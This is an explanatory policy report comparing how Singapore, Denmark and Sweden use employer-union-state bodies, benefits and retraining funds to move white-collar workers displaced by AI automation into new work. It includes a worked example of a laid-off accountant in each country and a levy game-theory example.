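# Can employer-union-state institutions in small states absorb fast automation of white-collar work?

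## The question and its terms

Tripartism is a way of making labour policy in which employers' organisations, trade unions and the government sit on one body and jointly work out training, wages or working conditions. On 29 April 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC, the national union federation) and the Singapore National Employers Federation announced that they would form a Tripartite Jobs Council to coordinate job redesign, artificial intelligence (AI) training and help for workers in occupations exposed to AI. The idea came from the union side, according to the ministry's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council*. By late November Singapore also had a council for healthcare jobs, as Yap (2026) reported in *New tripartite council formed to prepare healthcare workforce for the future*. Several small European countries have worked in a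 similar way for decades. In June 2026 governments, employers and unions from across the EU attended a three-day seminar in Brussels on AI and work, which Cedefop (2026), the EU's vocational training agency, ran with three sister agencies.

Cognitive automation, the use of AI for tasks that employers used to pay office and professional workers to do, could spread through an economy within a few years. It is far from obvious that standing bodies of employers, unions and government could cope with this. The question is whether such bodies, with shared money for retraining, would do better than workers and firms acting on their own.

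### The bodies

A tripartite institution is a standing body in which employers' organisations, unions and the government jointly decide or run labour policy. A meeting that a minister calls to end one strike does not qualify. The body's powers matter more than its permanence, since a forum that only gives advice is much weaker than one that controls a training budget. *Labour Administration and Social Dialogue*, a teaching text from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), lists functions that range from advising parliament to negotiating agreements and carrying out policy. Singapore's National Wages Council sits somewhere between the two. Its employer, employee and government members meet each year to write wage guidelines for the whole country, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *The National Wages Council Convenes to Develop Annual Guidelines* (2026).

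Employers' organisations and unions are together called the social partners, and a body they run without the state is called bipartite. The most important example here is the Swedish job security council, a type of foundation that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers and unions set up these councils by collective agreement, and employers pay for them. Singapore has a smaller-scale version inside individual companies. *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce* (Ng, 2026) describes company training committees in which managers and union representatives work out what skills the staff will need and plan the training.

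The International Labour Organization's idea of tripartism assumes three independent partners, but in Singapore the head of the union federation, Ng Chee Meng, is also a minister in the Prime Minister's Office. This affects how far one can compare Singapore with other countries. A union leader with a seat in the government can get a scheme going quickly but is badly placed to fight one.

### The countries

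Most academic definitions count a state as small if it has fewer than 10 or 15 million people, though some go up to 30 million, according to *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018). Singapore and Denmark, with about six million people each, qualify under all of these limits. Sweden, with a little over ten million, qualifies only if the limit is 15 million or more.

Population is mostly a stand-in for how much of a country's economic life depends on decisions made abroad. UNCTAD's *Economy, investment and finance* (2026) puts Singapore's combined exports and imports at 335% of GDP in 2025, compared with 25% for the United States. (The ratio can exceed 100% because goods passing through the port count once on the way in and again on the way out, while GDP counts only the value that Singapore adds.) Denmark and Sweden trade less than Singapore for their size, but far more than the United States.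 Firms in such countries sell at prices that world markets set. *Small States in a Global Economy*, a United Nations University working paper on small developing countries, adds that small states cannot decide the rules of globalisation, although a more integrated world economy may let them adapt quickly.

The pace of AI progress is one more thing that small states have little control over, because companies elsewhere build the leading models. A ministry in Copenhagen or Singapore can still regulate their use or subsidise their adoption. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's manpower minister, started from this premise in his *Plenary Speech at 114th International Labour Conference* in Geneva in June 2026, saying that "the key question is not whether change will come" but whether governments can manage it. Small countries may even owe their habit of cooperation to this sort of exposure. In *Small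 States and Small States Revisited*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2003) traced social partnership in small European states to a shared perception of vulnerability.

In this question, a small state is an open, trade-dependent country that cannot set world prices or steer automation technology.

### Four jobs: foresee, pay, match, compensate

Whether the institutions can cope is four separate questions, because they do four different jobs and can do one well while failing at another.

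Somebody has to foresee which occupations will shrink and which skills employers will want. The argument for a joint body is that employers know their own plans, unions hear what is happening in offices, and the government holds the statistics. Singapore's ministry did part of this work by surveying 2,560 businesses that together employ nearly half a million workers. Around 70% of the businesses had not adopted AI, according to Tan (2026) in *Tripartite partners announce new jobs council to support workers and businesses*, an article for the union federation. If large employers adopt AI first, as they usually do with new technology, the share of workers in firms without AI would be lower than 70%.

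A company that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor that doesn't, so companies have a reason to train too little. A training levy deals with this by charging every employer a small part of its wage bill and spending the proceeds on training. The standard worry about such subsidies is deadweight, which is money spent on training or hiring that would have happened anyway. Singapore now offers companies up to S$150,000 each towards the cost of redesigning jobs, and any of this that goes to a firm that had already budgeted for a redesign is deadweight.

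Matching means getting a particular worker into a particular opening. The Swedish job security councils do this, and so does the place-and-train programme, in which an employer hires first and trains afterwards while the state pays part of the salary. This way, nobody trains for a job that turns out not to exist. But employers must be willing to hire people who cannot yet do the work, and they may be becoming less willing. Jasmin Lau, who took over as Singapore's acting manpower minister in July 2026, said in November that most employers who take workers from another sector now want the retraining done beforehand. Most of the paying and matching falls under what economists call active labour market policy, which is public spending on training, job search help and hiring subsidies, as opposed to benefits.

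Then there is compensation for people who lose income, either for a while or for good. Denmark is the usual reference point. Its combination of easy dismissal, generous unemployment benefit and active labour market policy has the name flexicurity, and the logic is that workers will put up with losing jobs more easily if losing one doesn't ruin them. Singapore has done much less of this. Income support is not among the tasks that the partners announced for the Tripartite Jobs Council, and the government was still considering in November whether to pay its jobseeker support to more retrenched workers and for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026). ("Retrenched" is Singapore's word for laid off.)

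### Compared with what, and what would count as success

The comparison is with market adjustment, in which workers move through ordinary hiring, quitting, wages and private training, with unemployment benefit but no coordinated retraining. Market adjustment includes the benefit here so that coordination doesn't get credit for the benefit's effects. Some of Denmark's record, for example, may come from generous benefits rather than tripartism. Market adjustment also includes churn, the ordinary yearly flow of workers into and out of jobs, which occurs in every economy and is large next to layoffs. AsiaOne's *MOM reviewing worker support measures as retrenchments hit highest level since 2020* (2026) reports that Singapore's employers retrenched 4,620 people in the second quarter of 2026, about two in every 1,000 employees. Many times that number changed jobs for other reasons.

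In this report, an economy absorbs a shock if displaced workers and new entrants get comparable work or income within about two years, without a lasting rise in unemployment. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cuts or automates the work, not because of their own conduct.

The word "comparable" excludes cases like an accountant who now delivers parcels at half the pay, which employment statistics would count as a success. How large a pay cut still counts as comparable is a matter of judgement, though a tenth seems arguable and a third seems too much. "Or income" means a country can pass by compensating displaced workers well, even if it does poorly at re-employing them. The test covers new entrants because a firm can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave, and the graduates it would have hired never appear in layoff figures. Two years is long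 enough for a year's course and a job search afterwards. The test includes a condition on unemployment because a programme can succeed for its own trainees by moving them ahead of other people looking for the same jobs.

Singapore's recent figures give a rough baseline for the test. Of retrenched workers, 54.9% now have a new job within six months and 69.8% within a year, down from 64.6% and 77.9% a decade ago. Lau gave these figures in an interview reported in *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026). They stop at one year and leave out pay, so they are not enough to tell whether Singapore passes. But three in ten retrenched workers have no new job after a year, in an economy that has been growing at about 5% annually. Most retrenched workers are office workers. PMETs, the official category of professionals, managers, executives and technicians, make up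 about six in ten of Singapore's workforce and nine in ten of those retrenched. A decade ago, they made up between six and seven in ten of those retrenched.

Lau, the minister, blamed tariffs and conflict in the Middle East for most of the restructuring behind those numbers. Lau said AI was not yet displacing workers, though some firms were hiring more slowly while they tried it out. About two weeks earlier, Ng Chee Meng, the union chief, had said AI restructuring could be one of the causes. Both statements are compatible with the data, which record job losses but not the reasons for them.

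### Three kinds of shock

The test is harder to pass with some kinds of automation than with others. Three cases differ enough that evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

Slow automation affects a few occupations over a decade or more, as happened with typists and telephone operators. Employers stop recruiting and many of the workers retire or move into related jobs, so much of the decline happens through normal turnover. An institution that is good at matching people to jobs can help those who can't find new work on their own, and a mediocre forecast is good enough because there is time to correct it.

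Fast automation hits many office occupations at once, within a few years. If bookkeeping, customer support, routine legal work and junior programming all shrink together, the occupation a bookkeeper would normally move into is shedding people too. Courses fill up, the levy has to pay for far more trainees just as payrolls shrink, and a forecast that is two years late is useless. Jobs still exist in care, construction and work that AI makes more valuable, but they are further from the bookkeeper's current work and may well pay less. Advocates of coordination and advocates of market adjustment disagree most about this case.

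A third sort of advanced AI would also take the jobs that people retrain for. A worker could spend a year learning a new occupation and then find that a machine does it more cheaply. Neither better matching nor a larger training fund would help. Of the four jobs these institutions do, only compensation would still have a clear purpose, and a fund financed by a levy on wages would be losing its income at the same time.

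Fast automation and advanced AI are hard to tell apart while they are happening. The early signs of both are rising layoffs and slower hiring among professionals, so a government may have to commit money to retraining before it knows which of the two it faces.

### Telling a programme's effect from what would have happened anyway

Suppose 55% of the people who finish a retraining course have a job six months later. That is almost the same as the 54.9% for retrenched workers in Singapore generally, so it doesn't show that the course helped. An evaluator needs to estimate how the same people would have fared without the course, and there are three common ways to do this.

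In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which eligible applicants are offered a place. Only luck separates the two groups, so a later gap in jobs or pay that is too big to be chance is the effect of the offer.

Difference-in-differences is a way to estimate a programme's effect when places were not assigned by lottery. The evaluator subtracts the change in earnings among similar people outside the programme from the change among participants over the same period. If participants' earnings fall by 10% and the others' fall by 18%, the estimated benefit is 8 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel without the programme, which nobody can observe directly.

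Regression discontinuity uses a sharp eligibility rule, such as a minimum age of 40. People a few months either side of the cutoff are nearly identical except that some qualify, so a jump in employment at the cutoff is the programme's effect on people near it. Lau wants to remove age limits from some of Singapore's schemes, which would presumably be good for workers but would deprive evaluators of one of their better methods.

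All three methods compare people inside a programme with people outside it, in a labour market that otherwise carries on more or less as usual. If a trainee takes a job that someone else would have got, the comparison shows a gain even though the number of people in work stays the same. This error is small when a few hundred people retrain in a growing economy, but it could account for most of the measured gain if fast automation led half a profession to retrain at once.

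### The three positions

Advocates of coordination hold that employers, unions and the state can together anticipate a shock, share its cost and move people into new work faster than any of them could alone. Advocates of market adjustment reply that workers and firms, supported by unemployment benefit, find new jobs sooner than a committee can identify them, and waste less money. The most pessimistic view is that both camps assume there will be jobs to move to, and that neither committees nor markets can do much if human labour loses its value.

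## How Singapore, Denmark and Sweden move a laid-off worker to a new job

Suppose a mid-sized logistics company buys AI software that reconciles invoices and drafts the monthly accounts, and now needs two accountants instead of eight. One of those laid off is 42 and has worked there for eight years. This could happen in Singapore, Denmark or Sweden, probably with the same software, but what the accountant can expect afterwards differs greatly between the three countries.

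### Singapore

The accountant has about a month's notice. Singapore's Employment Act sets four weeks for anyone with at least five years' service, unless the contract specifies its own period.

The government need not be told of the layoff before the accountant is. Under the Ministry of Manpower's *Mandatory Retrenchment Notifications*, a firm with ten or more employees must notify the ministry within five working days of telling the worker, and earlier notice is voluntary. In March 2026 the ministry agreed to consider making advance notice compulsory. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Ministry of Manpower to review proposals to make advance retrenchment notifications mandatory* (2026), called this a significant departure from current practice. Koh and Goh (2026) reported in *Parliament supports motion on 'no jobless growth' amid AI disruption* that the ministry received more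 than three-quarters of notifications in 2025 at least seven days before the employee's last day. So the people who are supposed to help usually have at least one of the accountant's four weeks in which to do so.

A tripartite advisory, written by the ministry, the union congress and the employers' federation, guides severance pay but has no legal force. The usual norm is between two weeks' and one month's pay for each year of service, or roughly four to eight months' salary for our accountant. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, told parliament in October that 88% of employers had paid, according to AsiaOne. Only about a fifth of those who didn't pay cited financial difficulties. The ministry is now looking for ways to press employers who can pay but won't, which Ng reports may include restricting their access to foreign workers or grants.

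Once the ministry has the notification, it can bring in the Skills and Workforce Development Agency to help find jobs for the workers. The government created the agency on 1 July 2026 by merging Workforce Singapore, which handled job matching, with SkillsFuture Singapore, which handled courses. Tan See Leng, the manpower minister at the time, said in the *Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill* (2026) that jobseekers would have one place to go for career advice, training and vacancies. Workforce Singapore and its partners helped 355,000 people in 2025, and more than 600,000 took a course with SkillsFuture support. The accountant may never meet the agency's own staff, because the union congress's Employment and Employability Institute (e2i) delivers some of its programmes.

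Singapore had almost no unemployment benefit until April 2025, when it introduced the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme. According to the trade publication People Matters, the scheme pays S$1,500 in the first month, S$1,250 in the second, S$1,000 in the third and S$750 in each of the last three, for a total of S$6,000. Applicants must have been out of work for at least a month, and to receive each payment they must collect points for activities such as career coaching or applying for jobs. Workforce Singapore's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme* also lists an income limit, which is average pay of no more than S$5,000 a month over the past year. Our accountant would not qualify if they had earned S$6,500 a month.

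The income ceiling is the part of the system least suited to cognitive automation, and the government more or less agrees. In May 2026 the union chief, Ng Chee Meng, asked parliament to move it closer to the median pay of professionals, and Tan See Leng promised to study the idea. Lau said in November that the payment would also have to rise if the scheme were to support middle-income professionals. Few people below the ceiling have used the scheme so far. The Ministry of Manpower had estimated that about 60,000 residents a year would qualify, but the scheme had paid just over 3,500 people by the end of 2025, after nine months, partly because permanent residents could not apply until 2026. In the May debate, the opposition member Andre Low proposed redundancy insurance with no income ceiling. Tan rejected this, saying that Singapore's tradition was to invest in people rather than compensate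 them.

Every Singaporean over 25 has a SkillsFuture Credit of S$500 to spend on approved courses, and those over 40 have another S$4,000 for a narrower list. Those over 40 who take certain full-time courses can also draw a monthly training allowance of half their previous pay, up to S$3,000. So the state will pay an accountant who earned S$6,500 a month to study, but not to look for work. This helps someone who finds a course worth taking more than someone who already has the right skills and needs four months to find the right employer.

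In the other route, an employer hires the accountant under the place-and-train version of the Career Conversion Programme. e2i's *Career Conversion Programme* lists the current rates of state support during training: 70% of salary up to S$5,000 a month, or 90% up to S$7,500 for workers aged 40 and over or out of work for at least six months. Our accountant is 42 and qualifies for the higher rate. If the new job pays S$6,000 a month, the employer contributes S$600 a month during training, compared with S$1,800 for a 38-year-old colleague doing the same job.

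To get the subsidy, an employer has to offer a contract of at least a year at the market rate, and the new job must be substantially different from the worker's old one, according to Workforce Singapore's *Career Conversion Programmes (CCP) for Employers*. The second rule limits deadweight, since an employer gets no subsidy for hiring an accountant into another accounting job. The scheme covers around 30 sectors, but a worker cannot start a conversion alone, because an employer first has to choose them over others who lost the same sort of job. A version for professionals moving to small firms includes finance roles and begins with a three-day workshop, but it ends on 31 December 2026, according to *Programmes & Grants* from SNEF, the employers' federation.

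### Before the layoff: Singapore's committees and its new council

The company training committees are supposed to act earlier, while the accountant still has a job, and companies with a committee can apply for a grant. Unions had set up more than 3,800 committees by May 2026, covering over 300,000 workers. Almost four in five of the committees are in small and medium-sized firms, according to the Singapore Budget statement. Unions administer the grants. The state funds them, with S$100 million in 2022 and another S$200 million in 2025, according to Batam News Asia's *NTUC CTC grants nearly 10000 workers to benefit as AI adoption expands* (2025).

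This unusual arrangement gives the unions something to offer companies, but not a veto. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told a business conference in October that firms taking transformation grants should help their workers reskill but could still lay people off as a last resort, if they treated them fairly (Devaraj, 2026, *S'pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*). Most of the projects are not about office work. Only about 70 of the first 700 involved AI, and one recent grant went to a bus company for an automated tyre management system at two depots. In May, Sanjeev Tiwari, a union leader who sits in parliament, proposed requiring any company whose AI eliminates roles to draw up a transition plan with redeployment offers and funded retraining. Such plans are currently voluntary.

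The Tripartite Jobs Council is meant to tie these pieces together. One of the unions' aims for it is to bring the employers' federation into the training committees, which have so far involved only unions and individual companies. The council will coordinate funds held elsewhere, chiefly a S$400 million workforce transformation package that includes the job redesign grants. The employers' federation helps companies navigate that package. Our accountant might directly notice a government programme to train people who are "AI bilingual", meaning competent in both their own profession and AI. The Ministry of Manpower said at the council's launch that the programme would begin with accountancy and legal staff. Whether the training helps depends on how many accountants firms want afterwards. At our logistics company it would probably help two of the eight.

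The partners do not have equal weight. The Ministry of Manpower appoints the new agency's board, and its *Appointment of Inaugural Board for Skills and Workforce Development Agency* (2026) lists twelve members. One comes from the union congress, one sits on the council of the employers' federation and a third is on the council of another business association. The rest are company executives, three senior civil servants and the agency's own chief executive. The agency now also administers the training levy, which is 0.25% of each employee's pay up to a maximum of S$11.25 a month, so an employer pays no more for an accountant than for a clerk on S$4,500. Much of the remaining funding comes from the government's own budget, so the finance ministry has more say over the size of the system than either social partner does.

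### Denmark

Our accountant's experience would differ slightly from the usual description of flexicurity as a combination of easy dismissal, benefits and active labour market policy.

A Danish employer with a business reason for a dismissal rarely faces a dispute or a large bill, but dismissing office staff isn't quick. The Danish Salaried Employees Act gives office staff with eight years' service five months' notice, and it requires severance pay only after twelve years. Manual workers have much shorter notice under their collective agreements, so they fit the "flexible" corner of the triangle better than accountants do.

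Then the benefit begins, if the accountant belongs to an unemployment insurance fund. These funds are private associations with voluntary membership, and most have historical ties to a union. Members pay contributions, and the state covers most of the cost of benefits. After a year's membership and with enough recent income, a member can draw up to 90% of previous pay for two years. Professionals get a smaller share because benefits are again capped, at about DKK 21,000 a month in 2025, with a somewhat higher limit in the first three months for people with a solid work record. On a monthly salary of DKK 50,000, the accountant gets about 42% of previous pay, while a cleaner gets closer to 90%. Danish benefits are generous in length for everybody but in amount mainly for the lower paid, so many professionals buy extra salary insurance, often through their union.

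The insurance fund also holds the meetings with its unemployed members for the first three months, after which the municipality takes over. Until recently the municipality had to do this in a job centre and under a great many rules, which the government set out to change. The Danish Ministry of Employment's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025) is an agreement between the three governing parties and four others to cut spending by DKK 2.6 billion in 2030 and by DKK 2.7 billion a year in the long run. The parties complained that caseworkers spent as long documenting a meeting with a jobseeker as holding it, and there were 2.4 million meetings a year. Running the job centres took about half of all spending on active labour market policy.

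The agreement abolished the requirement for municipalities to have a job centre from February 2026. Most of the looser rules on meetings were due to take effect between then and 1 January 2027, when a new main law is due. An unemployed person close to the labour market, like our accountant, should have at least four meetings and one offer of training or work experience within the first six months. Caseworkers can excuse people who don't need this, and the parties expected that to apply to one in four. Two three-year trials will test whether the insurance funds should keep their members for four months rather than three, and whether some jobseekers should choose between the municipality, their fund and a private provider. The ministry will measure how both trials affect employment, which is more evaluation than most such reforms get.

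Most of this is probably harmless to an accountant who can write their own applications. The cuts to training are more worrying. The parties want to reduce spending on a broad category of guidance and upskilling courses, which cost about DKK 3 billion in 2024, by a further DKK 540 million a year in the long run. They also abolished the job rotation scheme, in which an unemployed person stood in for an employee who was away on a course. It was one of the few schemes that trained people before they lost their jobs. Jobseekers still have a right to vocational training on 110% of the normal benefit, and the agreement adds to the list of courses covered. But this right is for people who have no vocational qualification or an outdated one, so a graduate accountant would not normally be eligible.

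The parties estimate that the whole reform will permanently reduce employment by 550 full-time jobs. It saves DKK 2.7 billion a year, or nearly DKK 5 million for each job lost, so either the spending did very little for employment or the estimate is too low. This comparison is crude because the package includes benefit changes that may push some people into work and so hide losses elsewhere. The estimate also assumes a Danish labour market much like that of 2025, when unemployment was very low. The parties admitted that little is known about how municipalities and insurance funds behave when local discretion replaces rules, and set aside DKK 25 million to find out.

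Denmark's unions and employers have more control over a separate source of training money, the competence funds that many collective agreements have created since 2007. Employers pay a fixed yearly sum into the fund for each employee. Workers can spend up to two weeks a year on a course they choose, and the fund covers the fee and most of their lost pay. Unions and employers run these funds jointly, as they do the job security councils in Sweden. The funds suit an accountant who wants to learn data analysis while still employed, and some agreements also let people under notice use them. Two weeks is too short, however, for an accountant to retrain as a nurse.

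Finding a new employer is mostly up to the accountant. The insurance fund and then the municipality can suggest vacancies, and the reform gives municipalities a clear legal basis for using AI in this work. Five months' notice and two years of benefit give the accountant 29 months to look.

### Sweden

Before a Swedish employer decides on cuts, the law on co-determination requires it to negotiate with the unions concerned. Because six accountants are to go and the threshold is five, it must also warn the public employment service at least two months ahead. The law then gives our accountant five months' notice, as in Denmark. The traditional rule is that the last people hired are the first to go, but employers and unions can agree on a different list, and since October 2022 every employer may exempt up to three key people.

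The accountant next calls TRR, the job security council for white-collar staff in private companies. The national employers' confederation and PTK, which bargains on behalf of white-collar unions, have run it since 1974. Its member companies employ about a million people. The accountant can sign up as soon as the notice arrives and gets an adviser, who helps with applications, contacts with recruiters, plans for a business, or short courses. By the time the salary stops, the accountant may have had five months of help, compared with a few weeks in Singapore.

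The councils work like insurance. Every company under the agreement pays a small percentage of its wage bill, for many years 0.3% in TRR's case, whether or not it ever lays anyone off, so an employer that cuts jobs pays nothing extra for the help. The union has a reason to sign off on a list of layoffs because its members will get an adviser, and the employer has a reason to keep paying because a signed list saves months of dispute. The councils exist only where there is a collective agreement.

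Laid-off workers can get income from unemployment insurance and from their collective agreement. The insurance is again voluntary and run by funds with union ties. Since October 2025, a long-standing member with a full year's work gets 80% of previous pay for the first 100 benefit days, 70% for the next 100 and 65% for the last 100. At five days a week, this lasts about 14 months. Pay above SEK 34,000 a month doesn't count, so the maximum monthly benefit is SEK 27,200, or about 60% of a salary of SEK 45,000. For people aged 40 or over with at least five years at the company, the collective agreement pays a supplement that brings income up to about 70% of the old salary for six months or more. Workers under 40 can get the adviser but not the supplement.

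To receive the insurance, the accountant also registers with the public employment service, which contracts out much of its job matching to private companies. The service is often less useful to an office worker than a TRR adviser is.

Before 2022, an accountant at a firm without a collective agreement had only the public employment service. In 2020 the employers' confederation and PTK agreed on a reform, which parliament turned into law two years later. Employers got looser dismissal rules, including the three exemptions from the seniority list, and in return workers got a right to basic transition support, wherever they work. People whose employer isn't linked to a job security council can now turn to a public counterpart at Kammarkollegiet, a government agency. They qualify if they have worked an average of 16 hours a week for at least 12 of the past 24 months. The service is mainly advice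 and guidance, and is also open to people who still have a job. It does not include the supplement or the short courses that the councils can buy. The state also began to refund part of the fee to employers who pay into an approved council, and introduced a grant for workers who want to study in mid-career.

### The three systems compared

| | Singapore | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government, which appoints the agency's board. Unions administer the training committee grants and help deliver job conversion. | Parliament and the municipalities. Unions and employers run the competence funds. | Unions and employers run the job security councils. Parliament sets benefits and basic support. |
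| Who pays | The government budget, plus a levy of 0.25% of pay up to S$11.25 a month per employee. Employers pay severance, mostly by choice. | The public purse and members of the insurance funds. Employers pay into the competence funds. | Employers pay for the councils and get part of it back from the state. The public purse and fund members pay for benefits. |
| Whom it covers | Allowance: people who earned S$5,000 a month or less. Job conversion: people whom an employer agrees to hire and train. | Benefit: members of an insurance fund. Competence funds: employees under a collective agreement. | Councils: employees of affiliated companies. Public service: other workers with enough recent work. |
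| When help starts | Around the time of the layoff. The allowance starts after a month without work. | Normally on the first day of unemployment. | During the notice period. |

Singapore comes closest to a tripartite system on paper, and employers and unions do run parts of it. But the government appoints the board and provides most of the money. When the union congress wants something expensive, such as a higher ceiling on the allowance, it asks the ministry, which studies the request. One could call the arrangement a government system with employers and unions as well-placed contractors, which may be an advantage when speed matters.

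Denmark's reputation for tripartism predates its current arrangements, in which parliament and the municipalities are responsible for the part of flexicurity meant to get people back into work. Unions and employers negotiate wages and training rights between themselves and have long had seats on advisory councils, but they were not parties to the 2025 agreement. Seven political parties signed it on the advice of an expert group, and the government then had to settle the details with the association of municipalities.

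Sweden differs from the other two countries because its best-known institution, TRR, is deliberately not tripartite and has no minister on its board. Yet Sweden's 2022 reform is the clearest case in the three countries of all sides giving something up. Unions accepted weaker seniority rules, employers accepted wider duties to pay for transition support, and the state took on the cost of study grants and of support for workers not covered by a collective agreement. LO, the confederation of manual workers' unions, refused to sign in 2020, although two of its largest member unions wanted to, and took another year to agree. The negotiations were about rules for ordinary layoffs, in an economy where most people who lost a job could expect to find a similar one.

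## The case for coordination by employers, unions and the state

Advocates of coordination usually start from Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985). The book covers seven European countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) that kept their economies open through the turbulence of the 1970s with little trouble at home.

Among large countries, the United States and Britain mostly left declining industries to the market, and when the damage was too great they used temporary protection to push some of the cost onto foreigners. Japan and France tried to rebuild their industries before the market forced them to. A country of five million can neither push the cost abroad nor rebuild ahead of the market, so the small states "live with change by compensating it", as Katzenstein puts it in a passage quoted by Sidenius (1986) in *Peter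 J. Katzenstein*, a review of his book.

The bargain is roughly that workers accept the government letting foreign competition close textile mills, and in return they get wage policies, job subsidies and a welfare state. Government and employers agree to this because the mills' workers have votes and unions, and if they get nothing they will campaign for protection, which would be ruinous for a country that lives off exports. Central organisations of employers and unions negotiate the terms and hold their members to them. Katzenstein called the arrangement democratic corporatism.

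Katzenstein argued that coordination kept small states politically stable, not that it made them grow faster. Schwartz (2010), in *Small States in the Rearview Mirror*, points out that Katzenstein's book judged economic adjustment "with due regard to the requirements of political legitimacy". Several of the seven countries it covered were already struggling when it appeared, and in the 1990s the disorganised American economy did substantially better than its organised competitors. Anyone who applies Katzenstein's argument to AI can therefore use it to make a case about political stability, but needs other arguments to show that joint bodies get a laid-off accountant into a new job faster than the market would.

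The political argument carries over to AI fairly well, since a small state that held its firms back from using AI would lose business to places that didn't. Singapore's Economic Strategy Review, whose committees of business people, unionists and others reported in June 2026, advised against slowing AI to preserve existing jobs and recommended "career bridges" out of threatened occupations. One important difference from trade is that Denmark could tax its exporters' gains to compensate the losers, because the exporters were in Denmark. If much of the profit from AI goes to the foreign companies that build the models, a small state will have less to share.

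Katzenstein's evidence has weaknesses too. Sidenius admired the book but noted that its comparisons often rested on one or two countries, and he thought it treated contrary evidence less systematically than supporting evidence. He also doubted that a system could be both as predictable and as flexible as Katzenstein said. He thought predictability usually prevailed over flexibility, and that Danish examples of inflexibility would be easy to find.

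Being small is not enough either. Only some small democracies have built a social partnership that makes a difference to the economy, and they compensate people in very different ways. Some New Zealand politicians tried to build one in the 1980s and failed, as Schwartz notes, while Ireland managed something similar in the 1990s. Large countries are now also exposed to world markets, and the conditions in which social partnership developed have weakened. A country without a working partnership when automation speeds up probably can't create one in two years.

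### "No jobless growth"

Union chief Ng Chee Meng made the current version of the case to Singapore's parliament in May 2026, in a motion titled "An Artificial Intelligence Transition with No Jobless Growth". Business leader Mark Lee was among his backers, Ng Wei Kai reported in *Ng Chee Meng to ask Parliament to affirm no 'jobless growth'* (2026). Parliament adopted the motion unanimously, according to Ian Tan's *Ng Chee Meng* (2026), an article on the healthcare union's website.

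Ng Chee Meng opened the debate in *Motion on 'An Artificial Intelligence Transition with No Jobless Growth'* (2026) by describing two outcomes to avoid. In one, technology advances quickly and displaced workers fend for themselves. In the other, frightened workers fight the technology, as he said Hollywood writers and actors did when they picketed over AI. He proposed joint forecasting of the labour market, help for firms that adopt AI and train their staff, career guidance, and faster support for people who lose their jobs.

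Ng argued that stepping in after people have lost their jobs costs far more than acting earlier, and that workers who retrain before their roles shrink are far more likely to stay employed. He gave no figures for either claim. Workers who retrain early may stay employed more often partly because employers tend to retrain the people they already want to keep.

The government also emphasises early support. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that "support must begin before workers are affected", in *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Economic Society of Singapore* (2026). Jasmin Lau, then a junior minister, made a similar promise to parliament in her *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion* (2026). She added that firms taking public money for AI would have to provide some benefit to workers, and that "voluntary" could not mean "optional in practice".

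The condition on the job redesign grant works only on firms that want the money. Six accountants earning S$6,500 a month cost S$468,000 a year in salaries alone. A company that can save that much every year by automating their work will not worry much about losing a grant of at most S$150,000.

The vote was unanimous, but members disagreed about compensation. Gerald Giam, an opposition member, proposed a fund that would give every citizen S$500, paid for by companies that benefit from AI. In his *Response Speech at Motion "An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition"*, Tan See Leng rejected both the fund and Andre Low's proposal for redundancy insurance, calling them a "settlement" for people resigned to mass displacement.

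Such a settlement sustained the system in Katzenstein's seven countries. He counted more than cash as compensation, and Singapore's training subsidies would probably qualify. But training doesn't replace the income a laid-off manager needs to pay a mortgage. Ng seemed to recognise this, since he defended financial support during a job search as an investment in workers.

### Why firms train too little

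The economic case for a shared training fund starts with poaching. Suppose two accounting firms could each train their accountants to check work done by AI. The training costs S$6,000 per accountant and is worth S$10,000, after any pay rise, to whichever firm employs that accountant over the next few years. Half of those trained soon move to the other firm.

If only Ash trains its accountants, it spends S$6,000 on each and gets back S$5,000 on average, because half of them leave for Birch. Birch gains the other S$5,000 without paying for any training. If both firms train, each loses half its trained accountants but gains as many from the other, so each gets back S$10,000 per accountant trained and is S$4,000 better off.

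Yet neither firm will train. If Birch trains, Ash makes S$4,000 by training and S$5,000 by not training. If Birch doesn't train, Ash loses S$1,000 by training and nothing otherwise. Ash does better by not training in both cases, and Birch faces the same choice.

Now suppose the government charges each firm a levy of S$6,000 per accountant and uses it to refund the cost of any training.

| Ash's gain per accountant (S$) | Birch trains | Birch does not train |
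|---|---|---|
| No levy, Ash trains | +4,000 | −1,000 |
| No levy, Ash does not train | +5,000 | 0 |
| Levy, Ash trains | +4,000 | −1,000 |
| Levy, Ash does not train | −1,000 | −6,000 |

With the levy, Ash is S$5,000 better off if it trains, whatever Birch does. Both firms train, and each ends up S$4,000 better off than it would be without the levy.

These numbers are invented, and evaluations are needed to find out what firms actually gain from training. The result also depends on how many people leave. In this example, a firm breaks even without a levy if 40% of its trained accountants leave. If only 20% leave, it gets back S$8,000 on the S$6,000 it spends and would train them anyway, so the refund is pure deadweight.

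Ng warned of this sort of waste in his *Closing Speech on Motion on 'An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition'* (2026). If the government supplemented graduates' wages too early or too broadly, he said, employers might have less reason to pay full wages. In September, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a similar point about policy in general. He told public sector economists that the government was "not shy about intervening" but had to understand the incentives it created, as Tham (2026) reported in *Govt intervention to address disruption, uncertainty must follow basic economic principles*.

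An older objection, from the economist Gary Becker, is that if firms compete hard enough for trained accountants, pay will rise until the accountant gets the whole S$10,000. The accountant then has good reason to pay for the course, and no levy is needed. But it is hard for an accountant to find S$6,000 and guess which skills employers will still want in three years. Many employers also pay for skills that their rivals could use, which suggests that they keep some of the gain.

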